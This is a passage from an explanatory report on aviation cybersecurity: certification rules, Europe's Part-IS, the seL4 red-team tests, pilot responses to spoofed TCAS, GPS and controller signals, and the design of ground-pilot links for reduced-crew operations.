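2. It defines the scope. This means listing what needs protection, every point where people or data can enter, and how far it trusts whoever is on the other side. Here, the wireless link is a new entry point, and the airline's staff also handle the tablet on the ground.
3. It works out what harm an attack could do and rates it on the same severity scale as a failure. A false route that the pilots can notice and reject might be major, while altered flight-control software could be catastrophic.
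4. It traces the ways in which an attacker could cause that harm, such as a stolen tablet or a flaw in the program that reads the route.
5. It chooses protections. The aircraft might accept only routes from approved tablets, check their format, and wait for a pilot to confirm them.
6. It assesses the remaining risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the manufacturer changes the design and repeats the assessment.
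7. It verifies that the protections work, partly by having testers try to defeat them, and gives the regulator a summary of the evidence.

Companion documents describe methods for these steps and what airlines must do to keep the protections working in service.

Attacks have no stable rate, so the manufacturer judges how difficult an attack would be, given the access and skill it needs and the protections in its way. An attack with a more severe effect needs stronger protection against it. This approach is sensible, but it relies on experts having thought of the right attacks. A newly published technique can also make a judgement outdated, so the manufacturer has to revisit it.

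### From special conditions to general rules

By 2014, the FAA thought the subject needed a general rule and set up a working group of regulators and companies. In August 2016, the group unanimously recommended requiring manufacturers to show that security risks "have been identified, assessed, and mitigated as necessary". This wording is close to what Airbus had proposed for the 787 and the FAA had rejected.

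EASA adopted the recommendation in July 2020 through Decision 2020/006/R. The requirement for large aeroplanes became CS 25.1319, and EASA accepts the ED-202A process as a way of meeting it, under its guidance in AMC 20-42. EASA also added security provisions for small aeroplanes and helicopters.

#### The American proposal

The FAA followed in August 2024 with a proposal, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection*. It would apply to airliners, other large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Manufacturers would have to identify and assess the risks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", reduce them as necessary for safety, and give operators instructions for maintaining the protections. The FAA's list of possible entry points includes maintenance laptops, networks at airport gates, USB devices, wireless sensors, pilots' tablets and satellite links.

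The proposal's wording is less strict than that of the 787 condition, but the FAA still generally expects manufacturers to show that a design prevents malicious changes to the systems needed for safe flight. The proposal excludes electromagnetic jamming and physical attacks, such as cutting wires. It also excludes weaknesses that do not affect safety, such as those that would let someone steal passengers' credit card details.

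The FAA's main reason for the rule is efficiency. It issued 68 special conditions on cybersecurity between 2013 and 2022, each of which took its staff about 170 hours and cost $13,498. It estimates that a general rule would save it about $783,000 over ten years, at a 3% discount rate. It does not claim that aircraft would become safer, because it already applies the same requirements to each new design.

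Comments on the proposed rule closed in October 2024. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office by 1 June 2026. GAO still described the rule as a proposal in July.

#### Special conditions in 2026

The FAA has therefore kept issuing special conditions. Its *Special Conditions* (2026) of 1 June cover Honeywell's modification of the Boeing 757, the type the government had tested ten years earlier. Honeywell wants to connect the aircraft's "previously isolated" electronics to outside networks, including the internet and pilots' tablets. It must identify and assess the threats and effectively protect the electronics from unauthorised outside access, including access through maintenance work. It must also give operators procedures for keeping the aircraft secure after later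 modifications.

The Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions* cover a similar change to the Boeing 747-400 by the company Archeion. PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Hack-Proof Rules for Falcon 900EX Jet* describes another set of special conditions, effective from 18 June 2026, for a Honeywell modification to that business jet.

These cases show that an aircraft can acquire new risks long after certification. The delay to the general rule is also less serious because the FAA can impose requirements whenever a company applies to add such connections. Neither the special conditions nor the proposed rule covers unmodified older airliners.

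GAO found that the FAA's current approach, together with the proposed rule, followed all the key practices GAO had identified for reducing these risks. According to GAO, the FAA reviews the manufacturer's risk assessment, approves the test plans and examines the results before certifying the aircraft. If the protections depend on the airline, the airline must also run a network security programme that controls access and prepares for incidents. None of GAO's five recommendations was to change how the FAA certifies aircraft. Four concerned the FAA's budget reporting, its own networks and its monitoring of its cybersecurity strategy, and the fifth was for the Transportation Security Administration.

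#### Europe's Part-IS

The EU also regulates the organisations around the aircraft through rules known as Part-IS. Regulation (EU) 2022/1645 has applied to aircraft designers, manufacturers and airports since 16 October 2025. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203 extended similar duties to airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic services and others from 22 February 2026.

Each organisation must maintain an information security management system, which means assigning responsibility, assessing risks that could affect flight safety, and preparing to detect and recover from incidents. It must also consider its suppliers and check that staff with access to sensitive systems are trustworthy. If it discovers an incident or weakness that may pose a significant risk to flight safety, it must notify its authority and normally send a report within 72 hours.

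Part-IS addresses Airbus's old concern that a secure design can fail because of the people who maintain it. For example, an aircraft may check every file it receives, but that check won't help if an attacker can use the manufacturer's system to approve a false file. The rules have applied to airlines only since February 2026, so it is too early to tell how much they improve security.

### Locks on Bombardier network ports

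Protection can also be a simple lock. On 15 January 2025, Canada's regulator ordered owners of certain Bombardier Global business jets to install locking features on network ports, after finding discrepancies in the existing ones. The FAA sent the same order directly to known US owners in July 2025, then published it in February 2026 as *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026), which made it binding on everyone from 4 March.

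The directive covers 1,313 aircraft on the US register. The FAA expects each to need one hour of labour at $85 and $802 of parts, for a total of $887 per aircraft and $1,164,631 for the fleet. Owners who had not received the earlier order had six months to comply. The deadline was 4 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026).

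The FAA called the condition unsafe and skipped the usual consultation because it thought security would suffer if the problem were discussed before owners had fixed it. But it gave them six months to do so, whereas airlines had to fix the A320's faulty elevator computers before the next flight. The directive reports no misuse of the ports and does not disclose what someone could reach through them.

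Bombardier published instructions for this work in July 2022, two and a half years before the Canadian order. The China Airlines A300 that crashed at Nagoya had also not yet received a modification that the manufacturer had recommended but no regulator had required.

A lock stops a visitor or cleaner from plugging in a device unnoticed, even if the software behind the port has an unknown flaw. It does nothing against an authorised mechanic whose laptop carries malicious software, or against someone who connects by radio, so the manufacturer still has to limit what a connected device can do.

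### HACMS: containing an intruder

Most of these measures try to keep intruders out, but the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) explored what would happen if one had already got in. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017, used mathematical proof to build software without certain kinds of flaws.

One of its foundations was seL4, a small operating system kernel from Australia. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and determines which other programs may use its memory or communicate with each other. A kernel that works correctly can confine a compromised program to its own compartment, called a partition.

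In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checkable proof that the seL4 kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification describes. Unlike testing, the proof covers every possible state of the program, provided its assumptions hold. Later proofs showed that, with suitable settings, the kernel stops one partition from changing another's data without permission.

#### The Little Bird tests

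Boeing installed seL4 on the mission computer of its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. This computer handles tasks such as communicating with the ground, while another flies the aircraft. The engineers moved less trusted software, including the camera's, into separate partitions and concentrated on the critical parts rather than rewriting everything.

In 2015, DARPA gave a red team of professional attackers six weeks to reach the helicopter's flight controls. The team started with access to the partition that ran the camera software. It could crash that partition, but it could not get out of it or disrupt the rest of the helicopter.

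Klein and colleagues describe a later flight in a 2018 article, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. In February 2017, the Little Bird flew a route near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board who did not touch the controls. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

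These results are more convincing than a failed attempt to break in from outside, because the red team started inside an unimportant program, as many computer attacks do, and could not spread from there. Six weeks without success cannot prove that no route existed, but the tests also covered parts of the system that the proof did not.

#### What the proof assumes

The 2009 proof assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. It also assumes that a short section of assembly language, the code that starts the kernel and the handling of some memory functions are correct, and that the compiler correctly translates the C code into processor instructions. Later work removed the compiler assumption for some processors by checking the translated program. Devices that can write directly to memory could bypass the kernel, so engineers have to block them or include them among the trusted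 parts. The proof does not cover attacks by someone who can physically alter the hardware.

The protection the proof offers also depends on which partitions engineers allow to communicate, because the kernel enforces their decision even if it is a bad one. If they let the camera send commands to the flight computer, a compromised camera can send false commands. The kernel also cannot detect a false position from a satellite receiver, and protecting the radio link to the ground requires encryption as well.

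Isolating a program correctly also does not make it safe. If Boeing had run the original MCAS on seL4, the kernel would have protected it from interference by other programs, but MCAS would still have acted on false data, and the pilots would still have needed a way to stop it.

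## False signals that mislead the pilot, 2012 to 2026

Pilots decide whether to take over partly based on what their instruments show and what controllers tell them. Someone can influence that decision by transmitting a false radio signal, without breaking into any computer on the aircraft, so separating the networks doesn't prevent it. The disconnect button still works, but the pilot may press it when the autopilot is flying correctly, leave the autopilot on when it isn't, or switch off a warning that is still needed.

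Airliners are vulnerable to false signals because many of their radio systems accept any signal in the correct format. Designers built these systems to cope with weak reception and broken equipment, not faked signals. Interference can also be accidental. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) gives the example of a truck driver who passed near Newark Airport in 2012 and accidentally disrupted a GPS signal that the airport used to track departures.

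### Thirty pilots in a simulator

In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues studied how 30 pilots with current or recent Airbus A320 qualifications responded when such signals reached the cockpit. Each pilot flew the same half-hour trip four times, once for practice and then three times with false signals affecting one system per flight.

On one flight, the researchers targeted the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. TCAS first gives a spoken "traffic" alert. If the other aircraft comes closer, it gives an instruction to climb, descend or hold the present vertical speed, which the pilot must follow within seconds. The researchers sent up to ten phantom aircraft towards each pilot.

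Another flight ended with a false "pull up" call from the ground proximity warning system, about 500 feet above the ground on a normal approach. On the remaining flight, the radio beam that guides landing aircraft led to the far end of the runway, which left the pilot about 350 feet too high all the way down.

| Number of pilots, out of 30 | Collision warnings | Ground warning | Landing beam |
|---|---|---|---|
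| Abandoned the first approach | Not applicable | 20 | 26 |
| Reduced the alerts or switched them off | 26 | 12 | Not applicable |
| Felt at least some distrust of the system | 29 | 29 | 23 |
| Felt that the aircraft was less safe | 28 | 14 | 19 |
| Would do the same in a real aircraft | 30 | 27 | 28 |

The pilots obeyed an average of 4.5 false collision instructions before they turned the system down to a mode that points out traffic but gives no instructions. Fifteen left it there, and 11 put it on standby, which gives no warnings. They found the alerts distracting and were tired of responding to them. Of the four who kept the full alerts, three suspected the traffic was false but thought it riskier to turn the system down. The fourth did not know the mode without instructions existed. Two pilots flew back to the departure airport, and six made avoiding manoeuvres of their own, some of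 them above the planned cruising height.

Pilots reacted to the first "pull up" call almost automatically. The 20 who climbed away began climbing at an average of 404 feet. Only one of them also abandoned the second approach; 11 switched the warning off and eight landed despite it. None of the 12 pilots who eventually switched it off would have trusted it later in the flight. Eleven pilots put the collision system on standby, which brings the total to 23 of 60 flights and matches the 38% that Smith and colleagues give for safety systems switched off.

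The false landing beam was harder to notice. Pilots who abandoned the approach did so at an average height of 930 feet, little more than a minute before touchdown. They could tell from lights beside the runway that they were too high, though in fog they might not have seen the lights until much later. Four pilots landed by eye. Of the others, eight kept the landing system's sideways guidance for their next approach but ignored its height guidance, nine used satellite navigation, six flew visually, and three relied on a radio beacon or a controller's radar.

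#### What the simulator could not show

The pilots knew that the study was about cyber attacks, though not what would happen or when. This probably made them quicker to suspect a false warning than on an ordinary flight. Each pilot also flew without a real colleague, as the experimenter acted as a limited co-pilot and controller but gave no advice on decisions.

The simulator ran on two gaming computers, with generic controls and a model of the larger A330. On average, the pilots felt "somewhat" limited by it. It could not reproduce a genuine landing beam alongside the false one. The collision scenario assumed an attacker who could reach the aircraft over a wide area. The experimenter also conducted the interviews, which may have led the pilots to speak more favorably about the value of the exercise.

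The study shows that pilots will switch off a protection that keeps giving false alarms. It does not show how much this raises the risk of a collision, because no real traffic came into conflict with an aircraft after its pilot had turned the warnings down. It also leaves open whether pilots would treat a broken system differently, because no comparison group faced ordinary faults.

### When obeying and ignoring are both dangerous

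Flight safety depends on pilots obeying certain warnings without debate. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend, although their collision avoidance system had issued a command to climb. The other crew also descended, following the command from their own system. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system even when a controller instructs otherwise.

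The rule that pilots must obey collision warnings is right when the warning is genuine, but it also lets anyone who can produce a false warning make the aircraft climb or descend. An unnecessary climb or descent can injure people in the cabin and bring the aircraft closer to real traffic, whose crews may then get warnings too. A pilot who stops obeying the warnings avoids these dangers but risks a collision when a warning is genuine.

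As an invented example, suppose that after several false alarms a pilot is 99% sure the next one is false, and that ignoring a genuine instruction ends in a collision one time in ten. Ignoring the next alarm then carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of collision, which is enormous by aviation's standards, so being nearly sure is not enough. This reasoning favours the three pilots who kept obeying, at least while the manoeuvres themselves were safe. Smith and colleagues consider the traffic-only mode a fair balance because it preserves some awareness of other aircraft. That is reasonable if controllers know about the problem and keep other aircraft well away, but standby is much harder to defend.

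The ground warning creates a milder form of the same conflict, because climbing away from a runway is normally safe. The climb still uses fuel and takes time, and a diversion may cost the airline between £10,000 and £80,000, according to a British estimate that Smith and colleagues cite.

#### The warning of January 2025

Two of the study's researchers, Martin Strohmeier and Vincent Lenders, later studied the collision avoidance system itself with Italian colleagues. Their findings led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to publish an advisory on 21 January 2025, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, which describes two weaknesses in the standard that airliners use worldwide.

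One weakness could make false aircraft appear on the display and possibly trigger unwanted avoidance instructions, as in the simulator study. CISA knew of no remedy for it. The other weakness affects aircraft with older transponders and could stop the system from giving avoidance instructions. Airlines can remove this second weakness by fitting a newer transponder or the successor system, ACAS X.

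CISA rated the second weakness more severe, scoring it 8.2 out of 10 on one common scale and the first 6.1. The second weakness removes the protection directly, while false traffic does so only if the pilot loses patience. But airlines can fix the second weakness but not false traffic, which may therefore remain a problem for longer.

The researchers had shown both weaknesses in a laboratory. CISA had received no reports of real attacks and thought them unlikely because they would require very specific conditions. The advisory is therefore good evidence that the system accepts signals it should not, but not that airliners are encountering phantom traffic.

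### False positions from satellite navigation

Airline crews regularly encounter false satellite signals. Signals from GPS and similar systems are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft. Jamming drowns them out, and the crew usually notices at once because the receiver stops giving a position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver may keep giving a position, height and time that look normal. For this reason, IATA, the airlines' trade association, considers spoofing the greater danger (*Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment*, 2026).

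#### What a false position does on board

The flight management system uses satellite positions to steer along the planned route. If it accepts a false position, it can command a turn away from the real route while the map shows the aircraft returning to it. The autopilot flies this turn as commanded. Disconnecting the autopilot would leave the pilot flying by hand with the same false map. It is usually better to keep it on but stop it from following the flight management system, for instance by setting headings given by a radar controller.

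Newer terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, and IATA lists two errors that a false position can cause. If the false position is among mountains, the system can call "pull up" in clear air. If it is over the sea, the system can stay silent as the aircraft approaches a real mountain. The missing warning is more dangerous on any one flight because nothing prompts the crew to act, but crews may also learn from false calls to doubt the next genuine one, as they did in the simulator. Some of the system's warnings rely on a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, without satellites.

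Other equipment uses the same signals, so one false signal can cause several failures that seem separate to the crew. The aircraft may broadcast a false position to controllers and other aircraft, lose its text link with controllers because its clock is wrong, or lose its warning against running off the end of a runway.

#### How common it is

IATA, which collects flight data from more than 300 airlines, recorded 28.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures do not count spoofing separately, and IATA was still developing a measure for it. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported more than 700 flights with suspected spoofing in the Gulf by March 2026.

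Pilots report far fewer events than monitoring equipment detects. A presentation published by the United Nations aviation agency, ICAO (2026), found that pilots reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of the interference detected between December 2025 and May 2026, so the true number of events was roughly 12 to 38 times the number reported. A manager at Honeywell gave a multiple of 50 in Aviation Week's *Spoofing*. Honeywell sells navigation equipment and has an interest in a high figure, but the ICAO data suggest that he was not wildly wrong. He also cited 6,000 spoofing reports to EASA in 2024, a quarter of them during approach, when a crew has the least time to check its position.

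The effects can outlast the false signal. The same ICAO presentation covers 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% were broadcasting a reliable position again as soon as they left the affected area, but about 10% still had no assurance that their position was accurate when they reached the ocean. Over the ocean, crews have no radio beacons below them and controllers mostly have no radar, so the best ways of checking a satellite position are unavailable.

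The United States has had fewer such events, but GAO says interference around Dallas in 2022, which it attributes to spoofing, delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots had to use ground-based navigation and radar guidance.

On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico during military GPS jamming, killing all four people on board. According to AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*, the crew had reported losing GPS and asked controllers for headings. A controller asked the military to stop the jamming, then cleared the aircraft for a visual approach. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, so it is not yet known whether the interference caused the crash.

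#### What crews do about it

IATA recommends that before departure, airlines check notices of expected interference and make sure that the flight has routes and approaches that do not depend on satellite navigation. The aircraft's other navigation equipment matters more when interference is expected, so a broken radio receiver that would be acceptable on another flight may be a reason not to go.

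In flight, the crew should check the satellite position against radio beacons, the inertial system (which works out movement from acceleration and rotation), and what they can see. They should also confirm their location with a controller before troubleshooting, because a crew that resets its equipment first may lose the one good position it had. If the position is doubtful, they navigate by beacons, inertial data or a controller's headings, and land using a conventional approach. Afterwards they report the event so that mechanics can rule out a fault and authorities can look for the source.

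The Swiss regulator, FOCA, gives an example in which a crew switched off GPS, continued with other radio navigation and got the signal back after ten minutes. It considers the loss of GPS a small safety problem because aircraft have these alternatives, but thinks that spoofing may affect safety. IATA, however, found that GPS recovery took more than half an hour in a significant number of cases.

EASA (2026) updated its own advice in July, adding guidance on electronic flight bags (the tablets that carry charts and other flight information) and standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use when discussing interference. Standard phrases help because a controller who hears only that an aircraft has a "navigation problem" may not think to warn the next crew.

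### False instructions from a controller

A crew that knows its correct position may still receive a false clearance. Pilots and controllers now exchange many routine messages as text. ACARS carries short messages between aircraft and the ground, including messages from airlines. Controller–pilot data link communications (CPDLC) carries clearances and requests that would otherwise need a voice call.

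GAO reported on 21 September 2026 that ACARS and CPDLC messages can be intercepted and spoofed because both systems have limited authentication and encryption. Its summary gives the example of a false message cancelling a clearance, which could delay a flight or make it unsafe. GAO had already reported that ACARS messages were unauthenticated, in a report covered by Aviation Today (2020). *You talkin' to me?*, a study from the University of Oxford, likewise found no built-in security in CPDLC or the links that carry it, although faking CPDLC messages would require a more elaborate exchange than faking the signals that aircraft broadcast.

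The September report is more critical of the FAA than GAO's July audit of avionics certification because it covers the radio links outside the aircraft. The FAA had not completed formal risk assessments for seven of the eight systems GAO examined and could not detect all threats to them as they happened. The agency blamed budget constraints for the lack of monitoring tools. GAO made nine recommendations, including stronger authentication for both text systems, and the Department of Transportation accepted all of them. The report shows that these messages can be forged, but it is not evidence that anyone has crashed an aircraft this way.

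Voice radio has no authentication either, and people have misused it. In October 2016, a man with a radio told a Virgin Australia crew approaching Melbourne to abandon their landing. The crew climbed away and later landed safely. Police charged a 19-year-old, who pleaded guilty. In February 2023, German police arrested a man in Berlin on suspicion of posing as a controller and giving false instructions to aircraft, including police helicopters.

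The Melbourne crew was right to obey the go-around order, because a controller who gives one may have seen another aircraft on the runway, and stopping to question a real order would be dangerous. Voice has a protection that text lacks, because everyone on the frequency can hear it. A controller who hears a false instruction can correct it at once, and other pilots may notice an unfamiliar voice or a strange request. This protection fails if the controller is out of range of the impostor's transmitter. With text, only the crew may see the false message, but they usually have time to query an odd one by voice.

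### Why an attack looks like a fault

Pilots see the effects of a bad signal but not its source. Collision warnings without visible traffic could come from an attacker or a faulty transponder. Landing beams bend when they reflect off buildings and vehicles, and pilots learn to expect this. Smith and colleagues also cite unexplained ground warnings near one airport that turned out to come from a military radar. An attacker can imitate any of these effects, and the imitation does not have to be perfect, because real faults vary.

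Smith and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study in which crews identified most attacks on navigation and flight management but missed some.

Location is often the best clue to whether a crew has lost its position because of a broken receiver or interference. In an invented example, a satellite receiver breaks on one flight in 10,000 everywhere, while interference affects one flight in 100,000 over a quiet ocean and one in ten near a war. A crew that loses its position over the ocean is ten times as likely to have a broken receiver as to be meeting interference. Near the war, interference is 1,000 times as likely as a broken receiver. No map of hotspots exists for false landing beams or fake controllers' voices, so a crew that encounters one will reasonably assume a fault or a misunderstanding.

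Whether a fault or an attack caused the doubtful information rarely matters in the first few seconds, because the crew has to keep the aircraft safe and stop relying on that information either way. The cause matters when they choose a replacement source. A second receiver of the same type will probably work after a fault, but during an attack it will receive the same false signal, as will other aircraft nearby.

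### What helps

The most dependable defence is a source of information that the false signal can't reach. Two satellite receivers that agree prove little, because the same false signal can mislead both. The three flight control computers on Qantas 72 could not correct one another for the same reason. An inertial system receives no radio signals, but its errors grow with time. If it drifts by up to two nautical miles an hour, it may be six miles out after three hours without correction. A satellite position 60 miles from the inertial one is then clearly false, but one four miles away could be correct. Some aircraft also use the satellite position to correct the inertial one, so a false signal can gradually corrupt both. Receivers that use several countries' satellites help if only one satellite system is affected, but IATA warns that they cost more and may not withstand interference across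 the whole range of frequencies.

Authentication would stop most forged text messages. The sender attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. A time or serial number inside the message also lets the receiver reject a genuine clearance that someone has recorded and sent again. Authentication would not stop jamming or a false message from inside a controller's own system, and an aircraft with an expired key might reject a genuine clearance. Airlines and authorities in every country would also have to adopt it, which is one reason pilots will need other defences for years.

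An alert for suspected interference could spare the crew some of the diagnosis. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Patrick Gontar and colleagues (2018) in which pilots were less able to monitor the flight when under attack, and warnings reduced this effect. The crew of Air France 447 needed a similar explanation when their speed probes were blocked. A useful alert would specify which information to stop using and what to use instead. It would also need to be right nearly every time, because a false "interference" alert could lead the crew to ignore a genuine terrain warning.

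Such alerts could also come from the ground. Smith and colleagues propose receivers around airports to detect signals sent from the wrong place, and networks of volunteers' receivers to check whether an aircraft reported in radio messages exists. Controllers could then warn crews before they start an approach. The FAA does not monitor interference in real time, so it can currently investigate only after somebody reports it.

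Twenty-eight of the 30 pilots in the simulator study thought training for such attacks would be valuable. It could let them practise cross-checks and get past the startle before they meet a false signal in the air. Some also worried that it would teach pilots to distrust their instruments. Instructors can reduce that risk by mixing genuine warnings with false ones, so that pilots learn to climb first when the ground may be close and question the warning once they are safe.

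## Moving the backup pilot to the ground, 2012 to 2026

On an airliner with two pilots, the second can take over if the first collapses, and may notice a false position or a wrong mode. Airlines pay for this backup on every flight, although most flights never need it. Researchers and manufacturers have therefore asked whether one pilot, helped by automation and a pilot on the ground, could fly an airliner for part or all of a flight. They call this reduced crew operations. The ground pilot would control the aircraft through a radio or satellite command link, so an attacker who forged its signals could steer the aircraft instead of only misleading its crew.

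### The case for fewer pilots

Supporters see reduced crews as the next step in a long trend. Airliner cockpit crews shrank from up to five people in the early 1950s to two in the 1990s, because better equipment replaced the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer. In April 2012, NASA brought researchers and companies together to discuss single-pilot airliners. R. Mike Norman, a speaker there, thought the idea might save money, but according to the meeting's proceedings, the estimates left out its new costs.

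In 2014, NASA researchers Karl Bilimoria, Walter Johnson and Paul Schutte proposed that one ground operator could follow several normal flights, much as an airline dispatcher does today. If a flight had a serious problem or its pilot fell ill, an operator would give it their full attention while colleagues looked after the other flights.

NASA and the FAA also tested airline pilots in a simulator with current cockpit equipment, and Randall Bailey and colleagues reported the results in 2017. Pilots flying alone had a much higher workload than crews of two, and rated their own performance and the safety of the flight as significantly worse, but they coped with every failure in the tests. Both supporters and opponents of single-pilot flight can cite this result, since it shows that one healthy pilot can often manage but has less capacity to handle further problems.

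Manufacturers began with a more limited proposal than flying with one pilot from takeoff to landing, which would come later, if at all. Long flights carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns sleeping. Under extended minimum-crew operations, an airline would send only two, and one would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept. Both would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on this for the A350.

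### What the ground pilot would do

Driscoll and colleagues arrange the possible roles by how much authority the ground pilot has.

| Ground pilot | Pilot on board | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| On standby | In command | A way to detect that the pilot has collapsed and to give the ground pilot control |
| Active second pilot | In command | Video or other data, so that the ground pilot can help look out for traffic |
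| In command | Active second pilot | A safety-critical link with a short and steady delay |
| In command | On standby, perhaps eating or asleep | The same link, and time for the pilot to get ready if it fails |
| In command | Incapacitated | Control over anything that the pilot might have moved |

Even the second role may be impractical over oceans, where airlines would have the most use for it. Driscoll and colleagues cite work showing that the L band, a range of radio frequencies, has too little capacity for the video. The higher C band has enough, but in 2017 they knew of no suitable satellites in service or planned.

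The standby role includes the hardest case, in which an airliner has to survive the incapacitation of its only pilot. In the UK, 30 to 40 pilots, or roughly 0.25%, are unable to continue their duties in a typical year. A pilot who has a seizure may push a rudder pedal all the way down and jam a foot against it. The ground pilot therefore needs the power to overrule the cockpit, which raises the question of who has ultimate authority. The proposals for stopping hijackers failed over the same question.

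A healthy pilot may also be away from the cockpit when needed. Half an hour into a flight from Seattle to Beijing, a pilot hurried to the back of the aircraft to investigate a smell of smoke. The fire was serious enough that mechanics later replaced a third of the cabin seats. Had that pilot been the only one on board, the cockpit would have been empty, and the fire could have damaged the equipment linking the aircraft to the ground.

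### A rarely used system that must never act wrongly

Driscoll and colleagues accept that a backup can have lower availability than the controls it replaces, because it is seldom needed, but they do not accept lower integrity.

A backup that works 99.9% of the time may be good enough to meet the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Aviation doctors commonly accept a pilot whose risk of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1% a year, or about one in a million in any given hour. If the backup then fails to respond one time in 1,000, the combined probability is about one in a billion per hour.

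But a backup can send a wrong command in any hour of any flight, even while a healthy pilot is flying. If such a command can crash the aircraft, its probability has to stay below one in a billion per hour. A designer who allowed one in a million, reasoning that the pilot needs the backup only that often, would exceed the limit a thousandfold.

A collapsed pilot could not switch the backup on, so the equipment that detects the collapse and the equipment that lets the ground pilot take control must both run throughout the flight.

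#### Two links and three

Suppose the ground pilot sends each command over two independent links. The aircraft compares the copies because an error-detecting code alone gives too little protection at this level. For example, a faulty computer can create a wrong command and attach a valid code to it. The table compares the two ways of handling a mismatch with a design that has a third link.

| What reaches the aircraft | Accepts either of two copies | Needs two matching copies | Uses the majority of three |
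|---|---|---|---|
| All copies correct | Obeys the command | Obeys the command | Obeys the command |
| One copy missing, the rest correct | Obeys the command | Does nothing | Obeys the command |
| One copy wrong, the rest correct | May obey the wrong command | Does nothing | Obeys the correct command |

As with the disconnect switches, accepting either copy favours availability, while requiring both favours integrity. Only a third link secures both availability and integrity, as long as no more than one link is faulty.

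Some of the links can be inexpensive. If integrity is the main concern, one link could carry the full commands and another a compressed version or just a signal that permits the aircraft to act on them. Existing radios might have room for this smaller message. Three full links need more equipment, partly because the aircraft's body can block a radio signal during a turn. If each link has two antennas to prevent this, the manufacturer has to find room for six.

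#### What the ground pilot has to reach

A ground pilot who sends only a new heading or route would have little need for most of the cockpit controls, but one who replaces an incapacitated pilot would need many more of them. Driscoll and colleagues list the systems this pilot would have to control, each of which has contributed to catastrophic accidents when misused: electrical power, circuit breakers, fuel pumps and valves, trim, landing gear, spoilers, reverse thrust, brakes, de-icing, the heaters for the airspeed probes, and radios.

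Two designs could connect a central override box to the systems it controls. In the "Porcupine", a separate wire runs from the box to each point it controls, but the box may not have enough surface for all the connectors. The alternative is a new network that links the box to a small controller inside each system. The network replaces the separate wires but needs the same level of protection.

Many of the controls have no position that is always safe. The landing gear, for example, must be up at high speed and down for landing. An override that has two channels and does nothing when they disagree may leave the gear in the wrong position, so the override needs at least three channels.

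Circuit breakers are harder still. A breaker must open when a short circuit could start a fire, but stay closed when it powers something essential. A common solution uses two parallel branches, each with two breakers in series. If one breaker sticks closed, the other in its branch can still open, and if one sticks open, the other branch still carries the current. Three controller channels do not match four breakers neatly, so the simplest solution is to give the controller four channels too.

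Coordinating the channels is another reason to have a fourth. If a faulty channel, C, sends A a message to lower the landing gear and sends B a message to leave it up, A will find a conflict when B forwards its message. A can't determine whether C sent two different messages or B changed the one it received. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, and Leslie Lamport and colleagues proved in 1982 that four is the minimum number of participants that can reliably overcome one by exchanging ordinary messages.

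#### How a fault comes to look like an attack

Because the override box connects to so many controls, a random fault in it can look like a deliberate attack. Driscoll and colleagues call random faults "Murphy" and deliberate attacks "Satan". As an invented example, suppose that the fuel system and the landing gear each fail badly once in 10 million hours. If the faults are independent, both occur in the same hour only about once in 100 trillion hours. If both systems are then connected to an override box that sends wrong commands once in 10 million hours, a single fault in the box can shut off the fuel and lower the landing gear together, 10 million times as often as before.

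The box would therefore have to meet the strictest assurance level, A, for every system it could disrupt. Driscoll and colleagues think even that would not be enough, and that the box would need a "Level A+", which does not exist in the standards. A box that could do less harm would be easier to justify, but it would also be less able to undo an incapacitated pilot's actions.

### Keys, borders and delay

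The aircraft also has to verify that a command comes from the ground pilot. Authentication relies on a secret key, as it would for text messages from controllers, and someone has to own and distribute that key. Driscoll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a chartered aircraft. An avionics company makes the encryption equipment, and an aircraft manufacturer installs it. A leasing company owns the aircraft and leases it to an airline, which rents it to a charter company, which borrows its crew from a rival airline. Each has some claim to supply the key, and some may not want the others to have it.

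Flying abroad adds legal problems. Many countries restrict encryption or require that the government be able to read encrypted messages, and the easiest way to comply is to give the government the keys. But a government with a copy of a secret authentication key can forge messages as well as read them. Using separate keys for secrecy and authentication would reduce this problem, but the authentication keys must themselves be distributed secretly, which laws against secret communication may still prevent. If an aircraft has to change keys at a border, it must do so quickly enough that the ground never loses the ability to control it.

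Encryption also adds delay. When a ground pilot corrects the aircraft's attitude, the aircraft sends data down and the pilot sends a command back up, and each message must be encrypted and decrypted. Driscoll and colleagues give an example in which each transmission waits for a 128-bit block and carries another 64 bits of security data. At an assumed 1,200 bits per second, these 192 bits take 0.16 seconds, or 0.32 seconds for the round trip. Encrypted acknowledgements double this to 0.64 seconds. At a million bits per second, the same exchange takes less than a thousandth of a second, excluding computing time.

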